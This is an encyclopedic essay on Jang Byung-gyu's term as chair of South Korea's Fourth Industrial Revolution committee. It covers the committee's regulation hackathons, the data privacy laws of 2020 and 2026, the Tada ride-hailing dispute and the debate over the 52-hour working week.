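# Jang Byung-gyu on South Korea's Fourth Industrial Revolution committee and AI policy

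## Jang Byung-gyu, his committee and its hackathons

Jang Byung-gyu (장병규, also spelled Chang Byung-gyu and Jang Byung-kyu) is a South Korean software entrepreneur who founded and chairs Krafton, the company behind the online shooting game *PUBG: Battlegrounds*. From 2017 to early 2020 he was the first chair of the Presidential Committee on the Fourth Industrial Revolution, which President Moon Jae-in set up to advise on how the country should respond to AI, data and connected machines. Korean policymakers used "fourth industrial revolution" to mean the economic change they expected from these technologies. The post carried very little formal power, but it gave Jang a public platform and drew him into disputes over personal data, ride services and working hours.

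### From KAIST to Krafton

Jang was born in Daegu in 1973 and studied computer science at KAIST, South Korea's best-known science and technology university. In 1997 he and seven others founded the internet company Neowiz, where he became chief technology officer. He left in 2005, started the search engine company First Snow, and sold its technology to the portal company Naver a year later for 35 billion won. In 2007 he founded the game studio Bluehole. Before Moon's office picked him, he also co-founded BonAngels, a venture capital firm that invests in early-stage companies.

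Bluehole's early game *Tera* did badly in North America. In *장병규 크래프톤 의장 "익숙한 영역 벗어나야 새로운 가능성 열린다"*, 곽 (2026) reported on a talk Jang gave to young founders in Seoul on 28 October 2026. Jang said the mistakes with *Tera* taught him how foreign markets work and later helped him judge what *PUBG* could do worldwide. He also said that the pleasure of making things with colleagues had kept him absorbed in his work at Neowiz. A motivational speech is weak evidence of what he thought about policy nine years earlier. Still, it reflects the outlook of a founder who chose to immerse himself in work, which is relevant context for his objections to South Korea's legal limit on working hours.

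Jang remained active in business while he held public office. In November 2018, a little over a year into the job, he set up Krafton as a holding company for Bluehole and its sister studios, and in the same year the Chinese company Tencent paid $500 million for a 10% stake. He therefore had a commercial interest in how the state treated technology companies throughout his time advising it on the subject. This gave his opponents an obvious reason to discount his arguments, though it does not make those arguments wrong.

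### Who sat on the committee and what it could do

Short biographies often give Jang's term as 2017–2019, which is slightly too short. Son, in *Videogame developer Bluehole's chairman recognized by South Korean government*, dated his appointment to 16 August 2017 and the first meetings to 26 September. The committee was created that August, so the earlier date may be when the cabinet approved the committee rather than its chair. According to Ryu, in *Professor Yoon Sung-ro of Seoul National University Appointed as Chair*, Moon's spokesperson announced on 13 February 2020 that Yoon Sung-ro, an engineering professor at Seoul National University, would succeed Jang the next day. The extra weeks matter because Jang's committee was still in place on 9 January 2020, when the National Assembly passed the "three data laws", a set of amendments on the use of personal information.

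Moon took office in May 2017. In remarks in the South Korean government's *Korea National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2019* (2019), he recalled launching the committee right after his inauguration and credited it with choosing data, networks and AI as the three new industries to support. Officials abbreviated the three as "DNA".

The first committee had 20 civilian members, including Jang, and five government officials. Son named the heads of Startup Alliance, which supports new companies, and the Seoul Business Agency among the civilians. Moon's science and technology adviser was the liaison with the presidential office. Other ministries could send a representative when a meeting concerned their work. The committee's job was to discuss national strategy and review each ministry's plans and results, on subjects ranging from network infrastructure to welfare, employment and schools.

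The committee covered a wide range of subjects but could only deliberate, coordinate and advise. It could not legislate, fund the programmes it favoured or overrule a ministry. Its offshoots worked the same way. The Smart City Special Committee, formed in November 2017, brought together 23 private experts and six government members to advise on law, technical standards and cooperation with other countries, according to smartcity.go.kr's *Smart City Special Committee under the 4th Industrial Revolution Committee*.

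Jang chaired all this alone, as a private businessman. A chair with no ministry to defend and no political career to protect can criticise the government in public, and companies may talk more frankly to a fellow businessman. The drawback was that officials did not work for him. If a ministry disliked one of the committee's proposals, Jang could do little more than argue with the ministry or take the matter to the president.

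The committee's later history suggests that Moon's government came to see this as a weakness. Bu reported in *4th Industrial Revolution Committee 3rd Term Launches* that the third-term committee of March 2020, just after Jang left, still had 20 private members and six from the government. By the fourth term, in 2021, the co-chair was the prime minister, who, unlike Jang, could give ministries instructions. In *Launch of the 4th Industrial Revolution Committee 4th Term*, Koo counted 34 members, including 13 ordinary government members. With the prime minister added, the government's share had risen from a fifth under Jang to about two fifths.

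### The response plan of November 2017

About two months after its first meetings, the committee had its first big product, the South Korean government's *革新的成長に向けた人中心の「第4次産業革命対応計画」* (2017), roughly the "people-centred response plan for the fourth industrial revolution". The committee later counted the plan among its achievements, but the ministries issued it jointly under their own name. Officials probably supplied most of the detail, since two months is very little time for a new body to write a programme covering a dozen fields.

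The plan is the best statement of why the Moon government thought it needed such a committee. It began with slowing growth. The Bank of Korea put potential growth at 3.7% a year for 2006–2010 and expected only 2.8% for 2016–2020. The ministries blamed the old method, in which the state and the big companies picked a few industries and poured capital into them. Total factor productivity, the part of growth that extra labour and capital cannot explain, accounted for 15.4% of South Korean growth in 2016, against 33.3% in Germany. Forecasters expected the country's share of world shipbuilding to drop from 36.2% to 20% within ten years. People had also gained less than GDP growth suggested. Over a decade GDP had risen by 28.6%, but the official quality-of-life index had risen by only 11.8%.

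AI and data were supposed to help because they could raise productivity without more workers or capital. The ministries even described data as a factor of competition that would overshadow both. As one example, they cited a study of scans for metastatic breast cancer in which AI made errors in 7.5% of cases, human doctors in 3.5%, and the two together in 0.5%. The ministries were less sure about jobs and presented conflicting forecasts. The consultancy Deloitte thought that the effect by 2025 could range from a gain of 680,000 jobs to a loss of 1.64 million, depending on what governments and companies did.

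South Korea had some of the best networks in the world and more than half of the world market for memory chips. Yet only 6.5% of its companies with 50 or more employees used big data, and it was home to just three of the world's 186 "unicorns", private start-ups worth over a billion dollars. The ministries blamed this partly on excessive regulation, a shortage of skilled people and their own habits. Earlier governments had announced 19 "future growth engines" in 2014, nine national strategic projects in August 2016 and twelve new industries that December, and the overlap had made it difficult to support any of them steadily.

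From this the ministries concluded that private companies should lead. The state would support them by improving market conditions and acting as an early customer, for instance by buying about 3,000 drones over five years. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the plan, which set targets for 2022 in many fields: 20,000 "smart factories", up from 2,800; 400 financial technology companies, up from 208; and 5,750 livestock farms with automated equipment, up from 769. A government that intended to follow the private sector would not need a target for the number of fintech firms. How far the state should lead or step aside became the main theme of the recommendations that the committee sent to the government in October 2019.

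For Jang's committee the more pressing difficulty was legal. Much of what the ministries promised was against the law, or at least had no basis in it:

| Field | What the ministries promised | What had to change first |
|---|---|---|
| Health data | Link the records that public health insurance bodies hold, for research and AI | A new special act on health data, planned for 2018 |
| Gene therapy and stem cells | Allow research on a wider range of diseases | The bioethics act |
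| Finance | Let companies test new services outside the normal rules for a limited time | A new special act on financial innovation |
| Self-driving cars | Cars that drive themselves on motorways by 2020, with a driver ready to step in | Traffic law that assumed a human driver; rules on liability and insurance |
| Self-navigating ships | A first voyage by 2022 | Laws on crew numbers, port entry and safety at sea |
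| Electricity | A market in which small producers can sell power through brokers | The electricity business act, already before the National Assembly |

The committee could do none of this itself. Most of these rules had a purpose, and supporters who would object to changing them. Limits on linking health records protect patients, and minimum crew numbers protect seafarers' jobs as well as their safety. Setting a date for a new law in a plan would not make those supporters agree to it.

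### The hackathons

The committee responded with what it called the "regulation and institutional innovation hackathon" (규제·제도혁신 해커톤). These hackathons were closed negotiations in which companies, officials and civic groups tried to agree on how a disputed rule should change. Unlike software hackathons, they involved no programming. By 2019 the committee had a written manual for running them.

The hackathon suited an advisory committee with no authority over ministries. Such a committee has little to offer a company that wants a rule changed and little leverage over a civic group, but it can bring the two together with the officials responsible for the rule. If they agree on a common position, the ministry can draft a bill much more easily, and members of the National Assembly can vote for it without taking sides. The committee's weakness also helped, because nobody had to fear that Jang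 would impose a result when he had no power to do so.

In closed meetings, a civic group that has campaigned for years against the sale of personal data can explore a compromise that it could not raise in front of its members. But outsiders cannot see what each side gave up, or whether the organisers invited everyone with a stake in the outcome. The choice of participants matters because an agreement binds, at most, the people who made it. A group that stayed away or was never asked can keep fighting, with the added grievance that others settled the matter without it.

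A more basic objection is that changing rules is the government's job. A minister who consults all sides can still make a decision when one of them refuses to compromise, and voters know whom to blame if the decision is bad. Negotiation by consent gives every participant a kind of veto, and the groups with the most to lose from a change have the most reason to use it. It should therefore work best where each side wants something from a new rule, and worst where one side wants to keep the old rule. The dispute over personal data was closer to the first case, because companies wanted to use information that the law kept from them and privacy advocates had their own reasons to want clearer definitions and safeguards. The dispute over ride services was closer to the second, because taxi drivers stood to lose income from almost any opening of the market.

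Even after a successful round, most of the work remained, because the participants' agreement had no legal force. A ministry still had to turn it into a draft law or a new regulation, and the National Assembly had to make time to consider and pass any law. The Asia Business Daily's list of the committee's achievements credited the hackathon with "laying the groundwork" for the three data laws, a modest claim that is probably right.

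The hackathons' weak point seems to have been their link to the ministries. In April 2020, two months after Jang left, his successors announced that they would involve the relevant ministries more closely throughout the hackathon process, starting with the agenda. The Asia Business Daily's *4th Committee Strengthens Government Policy Recommendation Function, Reflecting on "Tada Issue" Response* connected the committee's changes that spring to its handling of Tada, a van-hailing service that taxi drivers had fought to stop.

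## Changing rules by agreement: personal data and ride services

Jang's committee ran its hackathons on the assumption that people with opposed interests can agree on a new rule once somebody brings them together. Two disputes tested this assumption. Talks on personal data in early 2018 led to a set of laws two years later. Talks on ride services hardly began because the taxi associations would not attend. In March 2020, the National Assembly passed a law that ended Tada's van-hailing service as it then existed.

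### Why companies objected to the consent rules

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act of 2011 normally required a person's consent before their data could be used. A company had to explain in advance why it wanted the data and generally needed new consent to use it for any other purpose. The lawyer 구태언 (2018) wrote in *인공지능 시대에 개인정보보호의 새로운 패러다임* that a company that broke the rule risked a fine of 50 million won, and the people responsible risked up to five years in prison.

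Rules of this kind suit AI development badly. A developer often wants to reuse old records for a purpose nobody foresaw when the customer signed up, and asking a million customers again is expensive. Kim (2020), in *Research on the Use of Pseudonym Data*, described the problem from inside the telecoms company SK Telecom. A firm needed separate consent for each of its services before it could analyse their data together. Most firms also held data only on their own customers, which helped them keep those customers but not find new ones. Start-ups had even less data. 설성호, 신현문 and 김병일 (2020), in *지능정보사회 대비 데이터 법제도 개선 방향*, a study for the state research institute ETRI, called the supply of good training data the most important bottleneck in applying AI.

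구태언 thought the consent rules failed ordinary people too, because users click "agree" without reading, and the click then protects the company, which has done all the law requires. Professor Hyunkyung Kim made the same complaint in The Asia Business Daily's *The Passage of the 'Data 3 Act' and Remaining Challenges*, citing a 2018 survey in which 70% of people did not check what they were agreeing to. This is good evidence that consent protected people poorly, but much weaker evidence for letting companies do without it, since people would then lose even the chance to refuse. In an essay printed alongside 구태언's, the lawyer 김보라미 argued that control over one's own data is a condition of democracy and should not be treated as a deregulation issue.

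The government of Park Geun-hye, Moon's predecessor, tried to avoid the problem without changing the law. Its June 2016 guideline treated data as no longer personal once a company had removed the identifying details, so the company could use the data without consent. In November 2017, civic groups filed criminal complaints against companies that had relied on the guideline and against the agencies that had combined datasets for them. According to *비식별 처리 분야의 국제 표준화 동향*, a survey of technical standards for de-identification, companies and agencies then stopped all such work.

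So by early 2018 companies nominally had permission but no longer dared to use it. The civic groups had stopped them but had not won a lasting rule of their own. This is probably why both sides were willing to talk.

### One record in three forms

The talks centered on three terms. The table illustrates each with an invented hospital record, using the definitions that later went into the law.

| Form | What the record contains | Who can trace it to the patient | Legal position since August 2020 |
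|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | Name, resident registration number, date of birth, home district, diabetes diagnosis, ten years of blood-sugar results | Anyone who reads it | A new purpose normally needs consent or another legal basis |
| Pseudonymised information | "Patient 48213", born 1981, Seoul, the same diagnosis and the same ten years of results | The hospital, which keeps the list of codes and names separately | Still personal information, but usable without consent for certain purposes |
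| Anonymous information | One of 2,140 women with diabetes in Seoul, with the average result for the whole group | Nobody, given reasonable time, cost and technology | Outside the law |

The middle form matters most for AI. A model that predicts kidney disease has to learn from individual histories, which a group average no longer contains. Kim criticized the data platforms that the government began to fund in 2019 because they offered mostly aggregate tables, which describe a market well enough but are of little use for training.

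An individual history can identify a person even without a name. One common measure of this risk is k-anonymity. If at least k people in a dataset share the same visible traits, such as birth year and district, an outsider who knows those traits has at most a 1 in k chance of picking the right row. With k = 2 the risk is 0.5, and with k = 20 it is 0.05. Kim gave 0.05 as the ceiling that American health institutions set in expert reviews, but said the risk in actual practice was between 0.13 and 0.5. A hospital can lower the risk by making ages and places less specific, but this removes detail that made the data useful. Even then, if all twenty people who match have diabetes, the outsider learns the diagnosis without knowing which row is the right one.

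### What the two hackathons settled

The committee held its hackathons on data in February and April 2018. According to *韓国における2020年データ三法をめぐる評価と課題* (金, 2022), the participants agreed to replace the vague term "de-identified information" with the three categories above, following the European Union's data protection regulation, the GDPR. They did not agree on what companies could do with pseudonymised data.

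설성호 and colleagues gave a more favorable account, saying the later bills were based on a "social agreement" between industry, civic groups and the government. Both accounts can be true if the agreement covered little beyond the definitions. But 金's footnote cites only the committee's February press release, so the April round may have brought the sides somewhat closer than 金 suggested.

In June 2018 the committee approved a data industry strategy that called for South Korea to build a "data economy", as other advanced countries were doing. Three members of Moon's party introduced the bills that November. The main one let companies use pseudonymised data without consent for statistics and scientific research. 金 judged that this simply reproduced companies' long-held position, and civic groups protested that the bill violated people's rights over their information.

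According to 金, lawmakers took a question that the participants had left open in their agreement and decided it in favour of industry. In 金's report, the civic groups objected on grounds of rights and did not accuse anyone of breaking a promise. But they had good reason to feel used, because they had helped to create the category of pseudonymised information, without which the bill would have been much harder to write.

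The National Assembly was slow to act even after the definitions were agreed. In *The 'Data Highway' Mentioned by Moon Takes One and a Half Years*, Choi found little disagreement between the main parties and blamed the delay on parliamentary deadlock over other matters. The bills had still not passed in October 2019, when Jang's committee sent the government its general recommendations and Moon urged lawmakers to act. The Assembly passed the bills on 9 January 2020, after two members of the small Justice Party asked the chamber to vote no.

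### What the three laws allow without consent

A company or public body may now process pseudonymised data without consent for statistics, scientific research and record-keeping in the public interest. Statistics can include market research, but not marketing aimed at one identifiable person. The company may also pass the data on if it leaves out anything that could identify someone. Two companies, such as a bank and a phone company, may combine their pseudonymised data through an approved agency.

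A separate provision covers personal information with names still attached. A company may reuse it without new consent for a purpose reasonably related to the original one, after considering whether reuse would harm the person and whether the company has taken precautions such as encryption.

In return, lawmakers banned re-identification and backed the ban with criminal penalties and surcharges of up to 3% of total sales. They also moved most supervision to the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), which became a central government agency with its own budget and powers of investigation. The credit information act also gave people new rights to have a financial company send their data elsewhere and to ask it to explain an automated credit assessment.

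Many details were left to the enforcement decree, and the argument started again over those. The March 2020 draft let a company reuse ordinary personal information only if it met all four of the draft's conditions. Companies protested that almost no real case would qualify. In May, Jang's successor Yoon Sung-ro offered to hold another hackathon on the decree, as Cho reported in *Controversy Over Obstructive Enforcement Decree*. The government then gave industry most of what it wanted on two points. It turned the four conditions into factors that a company must weigh together, and it dropped a rule that had largely confined the analysis of combined data to the approved agency's own premises.

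### Re-identification and the meaning of "research"

Six days after the vote, Choi Young-ae, who chaired the National Human Rights Commission, issued a statement of concern. As Jeong reported in *Choi Young-ae, Human Rights Commissioner, "Concerns Over Personal Data Misuse..."*, she pointed to the resident registration number, which every citizen has and which makes re-identification a particular risk in South Korea when pseudonymised datasets are combined. The commission had asked the National Assembly in July 2019 to define the permitted uses more precisely, and repeated its warning that November.

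For example, suppose an agency joins the invented patient's record, row 48213, to her phone-location and card-payment records. There are many women born in 1981 in Seoul, but perhaps only one who visits that hospital every third month, works in a certain building and shops in a certain street. A colleague might recognise her. Someone who also has a leaked file of names and registration numbers could then easily find her other records, and South Korea has had repeated leaks.

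Some evidence for this worry existed before the law passed. 김보라미 cited a government-commissioned trial, led by SK Telecom and published in April 2017, which tested data combined under the old guideline. Re-identification remained possible in a considerable number of cases, even after the companies had applied k-anonymity and related techniques. 김보라미 gave no percentage, so the size of the danger is unclear from this account. The legal ban on re-identification should deter a company with a reputation to lose, but it helps less once a dataset has leaked to someone the authorities cannot find.

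The other dispute was over what counts as "scientific research". In February 2020 civic groups asked the interior ministry to limit the term to academic work. Their reading was legally weak, because the amended act defines scientific research to include technology development and privately funded research. The bill's sponsors had also said openly that they meant the term to cover the development of new products and services. The regulator confirmed the broad reading in its guidelines of September 2020.

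Their point was stronger as an objection to the law itself. People may accept that a university studies their medical history to help other patients, and still refuse to help an insurer design a product. The law treats both as research. Companies could answer that useful drugs and diagnostic tools mostly come from commercial research, so an exception only for academic research would have done little for AI. The committee had called the theme of its talks the "harmony" of protecting personal data and using them. Kim Min-ho, a law professor whom 金 quoted, thought it more honest to admit that the two can never be fully reconciled.

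### The 2026 amendment

On 20 August 2026 the National Assembly passed an amendment that goes further. It will let companies train AI on personal information they lawfully collected for another purpose, without pseudonymising it or getting new consent. The regulator, PIPC, explained in *The PIPA Amendment Bill for AI Development Passed at the National Assembly* (2026) that developers had found pseudonymised and anonymous data inadequate for some systems, such as self-driving robots and tools that detect telephone fraud. Until the amendment, developers had relied on temporary exemptions of two to four years.

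Under the amendment, a company must meet three conditions together, according to *「개인정보 보호법」 개정안 국회 정무위원회 통과* (2026), the law firm Shin & Kim's guide to the bill as it left committee in May. Pseudonymised or anonymous data must be inadequate for the task, the company must have safeguards, and the project must serve a public or social interest with a markedly low risk of unfair harm to anyone. The company must then get the PIPC's approval. The PIPC's English summary joins two of the conditions with "or", as if either were enough. Shin & Kim's reading is probably correct, since the firm worked from the articles of the bill, and *Legal Frameworks for Enhancing the Lawfulness of Personal Data Processing* (2025), a study by KLRI, the state's legislation research institute, described the earlier drafts in the same way. The amendment takes effect six months after promulgation, so no company can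 use it before late February 2027.

The amendment suggests that the 2018–2020 settlement solved only part of the problem that companies had brought to the hackathons. Replacing names with codes works for tables of test results or purchases, but it works badly for video and sound, where the system may have to learn from the face or voice itself.

The new rule is a setback for privacy advocates because it covers raw data, but it gives them some control over how the data is used. The 2020 law lets a company decide for itself whether its project counts as research. Now the company needs a regulator's approval first, and the regulator must publish what it approved. Shin & Kim called this, in effect, a licensing system.

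### Taxi drivers and Tada

The law already favored the taxi associations, and their industry was large. Korea Exposé's *Carpooling Apps on Collision Course with S Korea Taxi Drivers* put the country's registered taxis at about 253,000, roughly two thirds of them run by independent drivers. The associations refused to attend the committee's hackathon on 1–2 February and said they rejected all discussion of reform for carpooling apps. The dates suggest that the data talks began at the same event.

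The taxi industry could also put pressure on companies directly. Hyundai Motor withdrew a 5 billion won investment in a carpool operator after the industry threatened to stop buying its cars, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Afraid of sharing*. The same article quotes Jang on the country's progress: "We are running, but developed economies and multinationals are flying."

The ruling party had no more success at first. On 28 December 2018, the heads of four taxi associations boycotted a meeting to prepare for a formal dialogue on carpooling, Aju Business Daily (2018) reported. They joined the dialogue in January 2019, but only after the taxi-hailing company Kakao Mobility had suspended its carpool trial, The Korea Times reported.

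Tada's operator, VCNC, instead relied on an exception in the rules on rental cars. The passenger formally hired an 11-seat van, and the company supplied a driver. Leading figures in Seoul's private taxi association filed a criminal complaint in February 2019. In October prosecutors charged the heads of VCNC and its parent company Socar, and Park Hong-geun, a lawmaker from Moon's party, introduced a bill to narrow the exception. The National Assembly passed the bill in early March 2020, and VCNC suspended Tada's basic service on 11 April. The Supreme Court acquitted the executives in 2023, too late to save the service.

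Jang had left the committee by then. On 4 May 2020 he apologised on Facebook, as Buaeri reported in *Former 4th Industrial Revolution Committee Chairman Jang Byung-kyu "Sorry..."*. He wrote that the public had freely chosen Tada, which cost more than a taxi, and that he was sorry both as a citizen of the country that had stopped it and as the committee chair who had failed to prevent it. He asked people who agreed with him to keep demanding that the transport ministry bring Tada back.

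On 6 March the transport minister, Kim Hyun-mi, had denied that the law was a ban and said that Tada could carry on if it registered as a platform, according to Lee's *Kim Hyun-mi, "'Tada Ban Law' Is Not True"*. In May the transport ministry, which preferred the name "Mobility Innovation Act" for the law, set up a committee to work out the details.

The minister was right that a legal route existed. Chambers' *Korean transportation law amended to open way for taxi hailing platform businesses*, a legal summary, noted that companies could get a licence to carry passengers in vehicles other than taxis, though no longer on Tada's rental model. Whether any would do so depended on the terms. The draft rules of November 2020 required at least 30 vehicles and a contribution of 5% of revenue. The Asia Business Daily's *Promised to Create More Tada Services... Reality Is a 'KakaoTaxi Kingdom'* reported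 the Korea Startup Forum's calculation that an operator would earn about 476 won on a trip but owe a contribution of 800 won, losing about 324 won. The forum represents start-ups and may have chosen assumptions that supported its case. But the market moved in the direction it feared. Kakao's franchise taxis grew from fewer than 10,000 in July 2020 to about 30,000. In October 2022, during a taxi shortage, the ministry was trying to revive the Tada-type licence.

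Jang was closer to the truth than the minister about the law's practical effect. His argument from consumer choice was less complete. Passengers gladly paid more for Tada, which shows that they liked it but does not answer the taxi drivers' complaint that Tada sold much the same service as theirs without the licence they needed.

Park Hong-geun later defended the law as the result of a "grand social compromise", in a letter reported in The Asia Business Daily's *Park Hong-geun Sends 12-Page Letter Criticizing 'Tada Ban Law'*. Opposed interests had reached an agreement of sorts, but it hurt Tada's operator, which had not consented to it. The company challenged the law in the Constitutional Court and lost in June 2021.

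### How the committee changed afterwards

Yoon was more cautious than Jang. On 19 February 2020, in his first week, he said that Tada had to coexist with existing industries and that the government should work to make this possible, as Buaeri reported in *Yoon Sung-ro "Committed to Regulatory Innovation... Tada Needs Coexistence with Existing Industries"*. That April, the committee decided to involve ministries earlier in its hackathons, tacitly admitting that they had come in too late under Jang.

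The larger change came in May 2021, when the prime minister joined Yoon as co-chair. According to Koo, only three of the previous private members stayed on, and data and AI specialists took a larger share of the seats. The prime minister's presence let the committee press the transport ministry over the contribution that made Tada's model unprofitable, whereas Jang could only appeal on Facebook. The committee still could not make the taxi associations attend a hackathon, and the attempt at agreement had first failed when they refused to attend in 2018.

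## The 2019 recommendations on talent, working hours and the role of government

On 25 October 2019 Jang presented the committee's recommendations to the government (대정부 권고안). The committee's civilian members and outside experts wrote them, so Jang could go further than the ministries had in their 2017 response plan. One part covered society, including work, education and social security, another covered industries such as health, finance and transport, and a third covered what the committee thought all of these areas needed, including data, AI and a better environment for start-ups.

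The 2019 recommendations centred on talent (인재), by which the committee meant people who create new products and methods and whose employers judge them by results. The committee wanted the government to stop applying the 52-hour limit on the working week uniformly and to change labour law to accommodate more varied kinds of work. It also called for universities to have more freedom over their finances and decisions, and for better social protection for people who lost out from economic change. It said the government should support private innovators and stop directing them.

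This put Jang at odds with the president who had appointed him, because the limit was one of Moon's main social policies.

### What the limit changed

Before 2018 a South Korean employer could legally ask for 68 hours a week. The standard week was 40 hours and overtime could add 12, but the labour ministry did not count weekend work as overtime, which allowed two more eight-hour days. The amended Labor Standards Act included weekend work in the overtime limit, reducing the maximum to 52 hours. Moon described the change as a way to reduce deaths from overwork, industrial accidents and drowsy driving, according to the World Economic Forum's *South Korea has limited a working week to 52 hours* (2018). An executive whose company broke the limit could go to prison for up to two years.

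The limit on working hours applied to companies with 300 or more employees from July 2018 and was due to apply to those with 50 to 299 from January 2020. Jang spoke roughly ten weeks before the second date, when the limit would reach many growing technology companies. ETNews' *Number of Businesses with Negative Views towards Current Government Policies on Employment* (2019) had reported in May that innovative firms had made no preparations for the limit and were also struggling with a higher minimum wage.

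### Jang's argument

Jang started from the claim that a country's competitiveness in AI and similar fields depends on a fairly small number of very capable people. Machines and capital are easy to get, but someone has to work out what to do with them. The claim is plausible for software, where a small team can produce something that millions of people use, and Jang's own company had become rich from one game.

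Jang then argued that skilled people's work cannot be measured in hours. An extra hour on an assembly line yields roughly another hour's output, but a programmer may solve a problem in an afternoon after failing for a month. The useful measure is whether the product works. He concluded that a uniform limit on working hours, designed for factories, harms skilled people, who cannot work as they wish, and the firms that rely on them to compete.

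Jang's last step does not follow from the one before it, because if output does not depend on hours, a limit on hours need not reduce output much. He needs another premise to reach his conclusion. He could argue that creative work comes in bursts, so a developer close to a release loses a great deal by stopping at hour 52. This is a claim about productivity that evidence could settle. He could instead argue that adults have a right to work as much as they like, a claim about freedom that would still stand even if long hours turned out to be useless.

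His view of the state rests on similar reasoning. Officials cannot know which products or skills will succeed, so they should leave those choices to people who bear the consequences. The ministries had partly admitted this in 2017, when they blamed their overlapping lists of favoured industries for past failures. The same reasoning explains why he grouped universities with working hours, since a university that needs permission to change what it teaches will be slow to respond when companies start to need different skills. The usual worry about university autonomy is that the strongest institutions gain most from it, and Jang offers little to students at the others.

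Uncertainty is a weaker reason to let private firms decide in labour law than in industrial policy, because letting them decide works well only where they bear the consequences of their mistakes. A company that backs the wrong product loses its own money, but much of the harm from overwork falls on staff, their families and the health system.

### The case for keeping the limit

South Korea already had unusually long working hours. More than one in ten Koreans worked 60-hour weeks, according to the OECD's *Good jobs for all in a changing world of work* (2020), a preliminary assessment of the reform. Ahn (2025) reported in *South Korea’s 4.5-day workweek plan stirs business backlash* that the average had fallen by 2023 but was still 1,874 hours a year, more than three standard working weeks above the OECD average of 1,742.

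Jang's opponents found some of their best examples in his own industry. Game studios are known for "crunch", the weeks or months of very long days before a release. In 2017 the state compensation agency accepted that overwork had contributed to the death of a developer in his twenties at a subsidiary of Netmarble, one of the country's largest game companies. At a union forum on working hours and health held under Moon's successor, Yoon Suk-yeol, the head of the union branch at the game company Smilegate spoke about the dangers of crunch for IT workers. Yang Kyung-soo, president of the Korean Confederation of Trade Unions, told the same forum that overwork killed 500 people a year across all industries. This is a campaigner's round number, but even a much smaller number of deaths would justify some limit on working hours.

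Unequal bargaining power is the most serious problem for the argument from freedom. Jang had helped found the companies he worked for, and a founder who works all night owns part of the result. Company directors are generally not employees under the Labor Standards Act, so the limit does not stop them. It applies to the people they hire, most of whom own little or none of the company. An employee can refuse to work a seventieth hour, but the manager who asked also decides on promotions, and if a few colleagues agree, those who refuse look lazy. A legal limit lets all of them refuse without anyone having to go first.

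In Jang's defense, some employees do want the extra hours, to learn quickly or because they believe in the product, and a uniform rule doesn't account for them. But it is hard to write a law that lets them work longer without also removing protection from employees who only appear willing.

### The flexibility already in the law

Part of the dispute was about whether Jang had described the law fairly. An employer can already depart from the same 52 hours every week in several ways. 권 (2026), in *산업부 장관 "일할 의지 막지 말아야" vs 노동부 장관 "지금도 엄청난 이익"*, gave the maximum periods that applied in August 2026:

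| Arrangement | What the employer can do | Longest period |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible hours (탄력근로제) | Balance long weeks against short ones, so that regular hours average 40 | 6 months |
| Selective hours (선택근로제) | Let employees choose when they work, again within an average | 3 months |
| Special extension (특별연장근로) | Go beyond 52 hours with the labour ministry's approval | As approved |

The six-month period came from a February 2019 deal in the national council where unions, employers and the government negotiate (조, 2019, *주 52시간 근무제도, 일하는 방식의 패러다임 변화를 위한 촉진제*). The deal was not yet law when Jang spoke that October.

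Flexible working hours can allow very long weeks. In *탄력근로제의 건강 영향과 노동자 건강권 보장 방안*, 류현철 (2019) worked through an example for a labour health institute. An employer schedules 52 regular hours a week for twelve weeks and 28 for the next twelve, which averages 40. The employer may still add 12 hours of overtime each week, which brings the busy half to 64 hours a week. If one six-month period ends with its busy half and the next begins with its own, the employee works 64 hours a week for 24 weeks in a row.

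Depending on one's side, this suggests either that developers can work in bursts under the existing law or that the law is already too loose. Unions and doctors took the latter view. At a press conference on 2 April 2019, reported in 강상철's *과로사 합법화 터주는 '탄력근로제 확대' 현장 증언 봇물* (2019), 215 doctors opposed the longer averaging period. Their speaker said that two doctors had recently died of overwork. The group wanted the National Assembly to look first at the industries and jobs that the limit did not cover. They were not responding to Jang, whose recommendations came six months later. Jang thought the limit too rigid for skilled work, while the doctors objected even to a modest loosening that moderate union leaders had accepted.

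In 2019, the government responded to employers by offering more time to adjust to the 52-hour workweek. Hwang Deok-soon, Moon's senior secretary for jobs, said that smaller firms might get a grace period, according to *S. Korea mulls supplementary measures to soft land 52-hour workweek for SMEs* (2019). Hong reported in *Small biz faces easier transition to 52-hour work week under new measures* that the government then lengthened the period in which it would guide firms that were making an honest effort, and promised more leeway in busy seasons. These measures helped small companies that were short of staff, but they did not address Jang's more basic complaint that the law treated software engineers like machine operators.

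### Do longer hours produce innovation?

The two sides disagree about whether innovative companies need their employees to work longer or need better ways to motivate and organise them. There is a fair amount of evidence on how the limit on working hours affected the hours people worked, some on its effect on jobs and sales, and almost none on its effect on new products, which is what Jang cared about.

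The labour ministry had the telecoms company KT and the card company BC Card analyse how long workers stayed in four office districts in and around Seoul, including Pangyo, where many game companies have their offices. *산업보건* (2019), an occupational health journal, reported that workers spent an average of 13.5 minutes less a day in the area in March to May 2019 than in the same months of 2018, or a little more than an hour over five days. Many of those workers had never worked close to 52 hours a week, and some worked for firms that the limit did not yet cover, so the average may hide a large change for a few. The comparison also had no control group. Still, the small drop suggests that the limit had not transformed office work within a year.

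The government also collected examples of technology firms that coped with the 52-hour limit. One video streaming company whose programmers' hours had risen sharply required everyone to be present from 11 a.m. to 4 p.m., let them choose their remaining hours, and hired two more people. Nobody then exceeded 52 hours, according to Moon Chaeseok's September 2021 article, *Government: "52-hour workweek fully compliant"*. This shows that the firm could comply, but officials picked the example, and a start-up with little money may not be able to find or hire two more programmers.

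The strongest evidence for the employers' case came in December 2026 from the Korea Development Institute (KDI), a state think tank. It estimated that regular employment at manufacturers with 300 or more staff fell by 8.2%, and sales by 13.7%, according to 헤럴드경제's *KDI “주 52시간 상한 유지하되 유연근로 늘려야”…300인 이상 제조업 고용 8.2%↓* (2026). The fall in employment counts against the hope that companies would hire more people to make up for the lost hours.

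But KDI saw no such fall at workplaces that used flexible or selective hours. It advised the government to keep the 52-hour limit and lengthen the averaging period, which is six months in South Korea and up to a year in ten other countries, including Germany. If KDI is right, the law did do harm, as Jang said, but more because of the short averaging period than the limit itself. However, firms that adopt flexible hours may be better managed or have steadier orders, which could explain the difference. A fall in a factory's sales is also weak evidence about whether a game studio has fewer good ideas.

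Yeo Youngjun of the National Assembly Futures Institute, the parliament's research body, compared AI industrial policy in South Korea and China. Yeo then argued in Financial News' *Rather Than Easing the 52-Hour Maximum Workweek Regulation for R&D* (2025) that workplace incentives would do more than exempting researchers from the 52-hour limit. Yeo said engineers at big American technology companies choose to work longer because they hold stock options and gain when the company's value rises.

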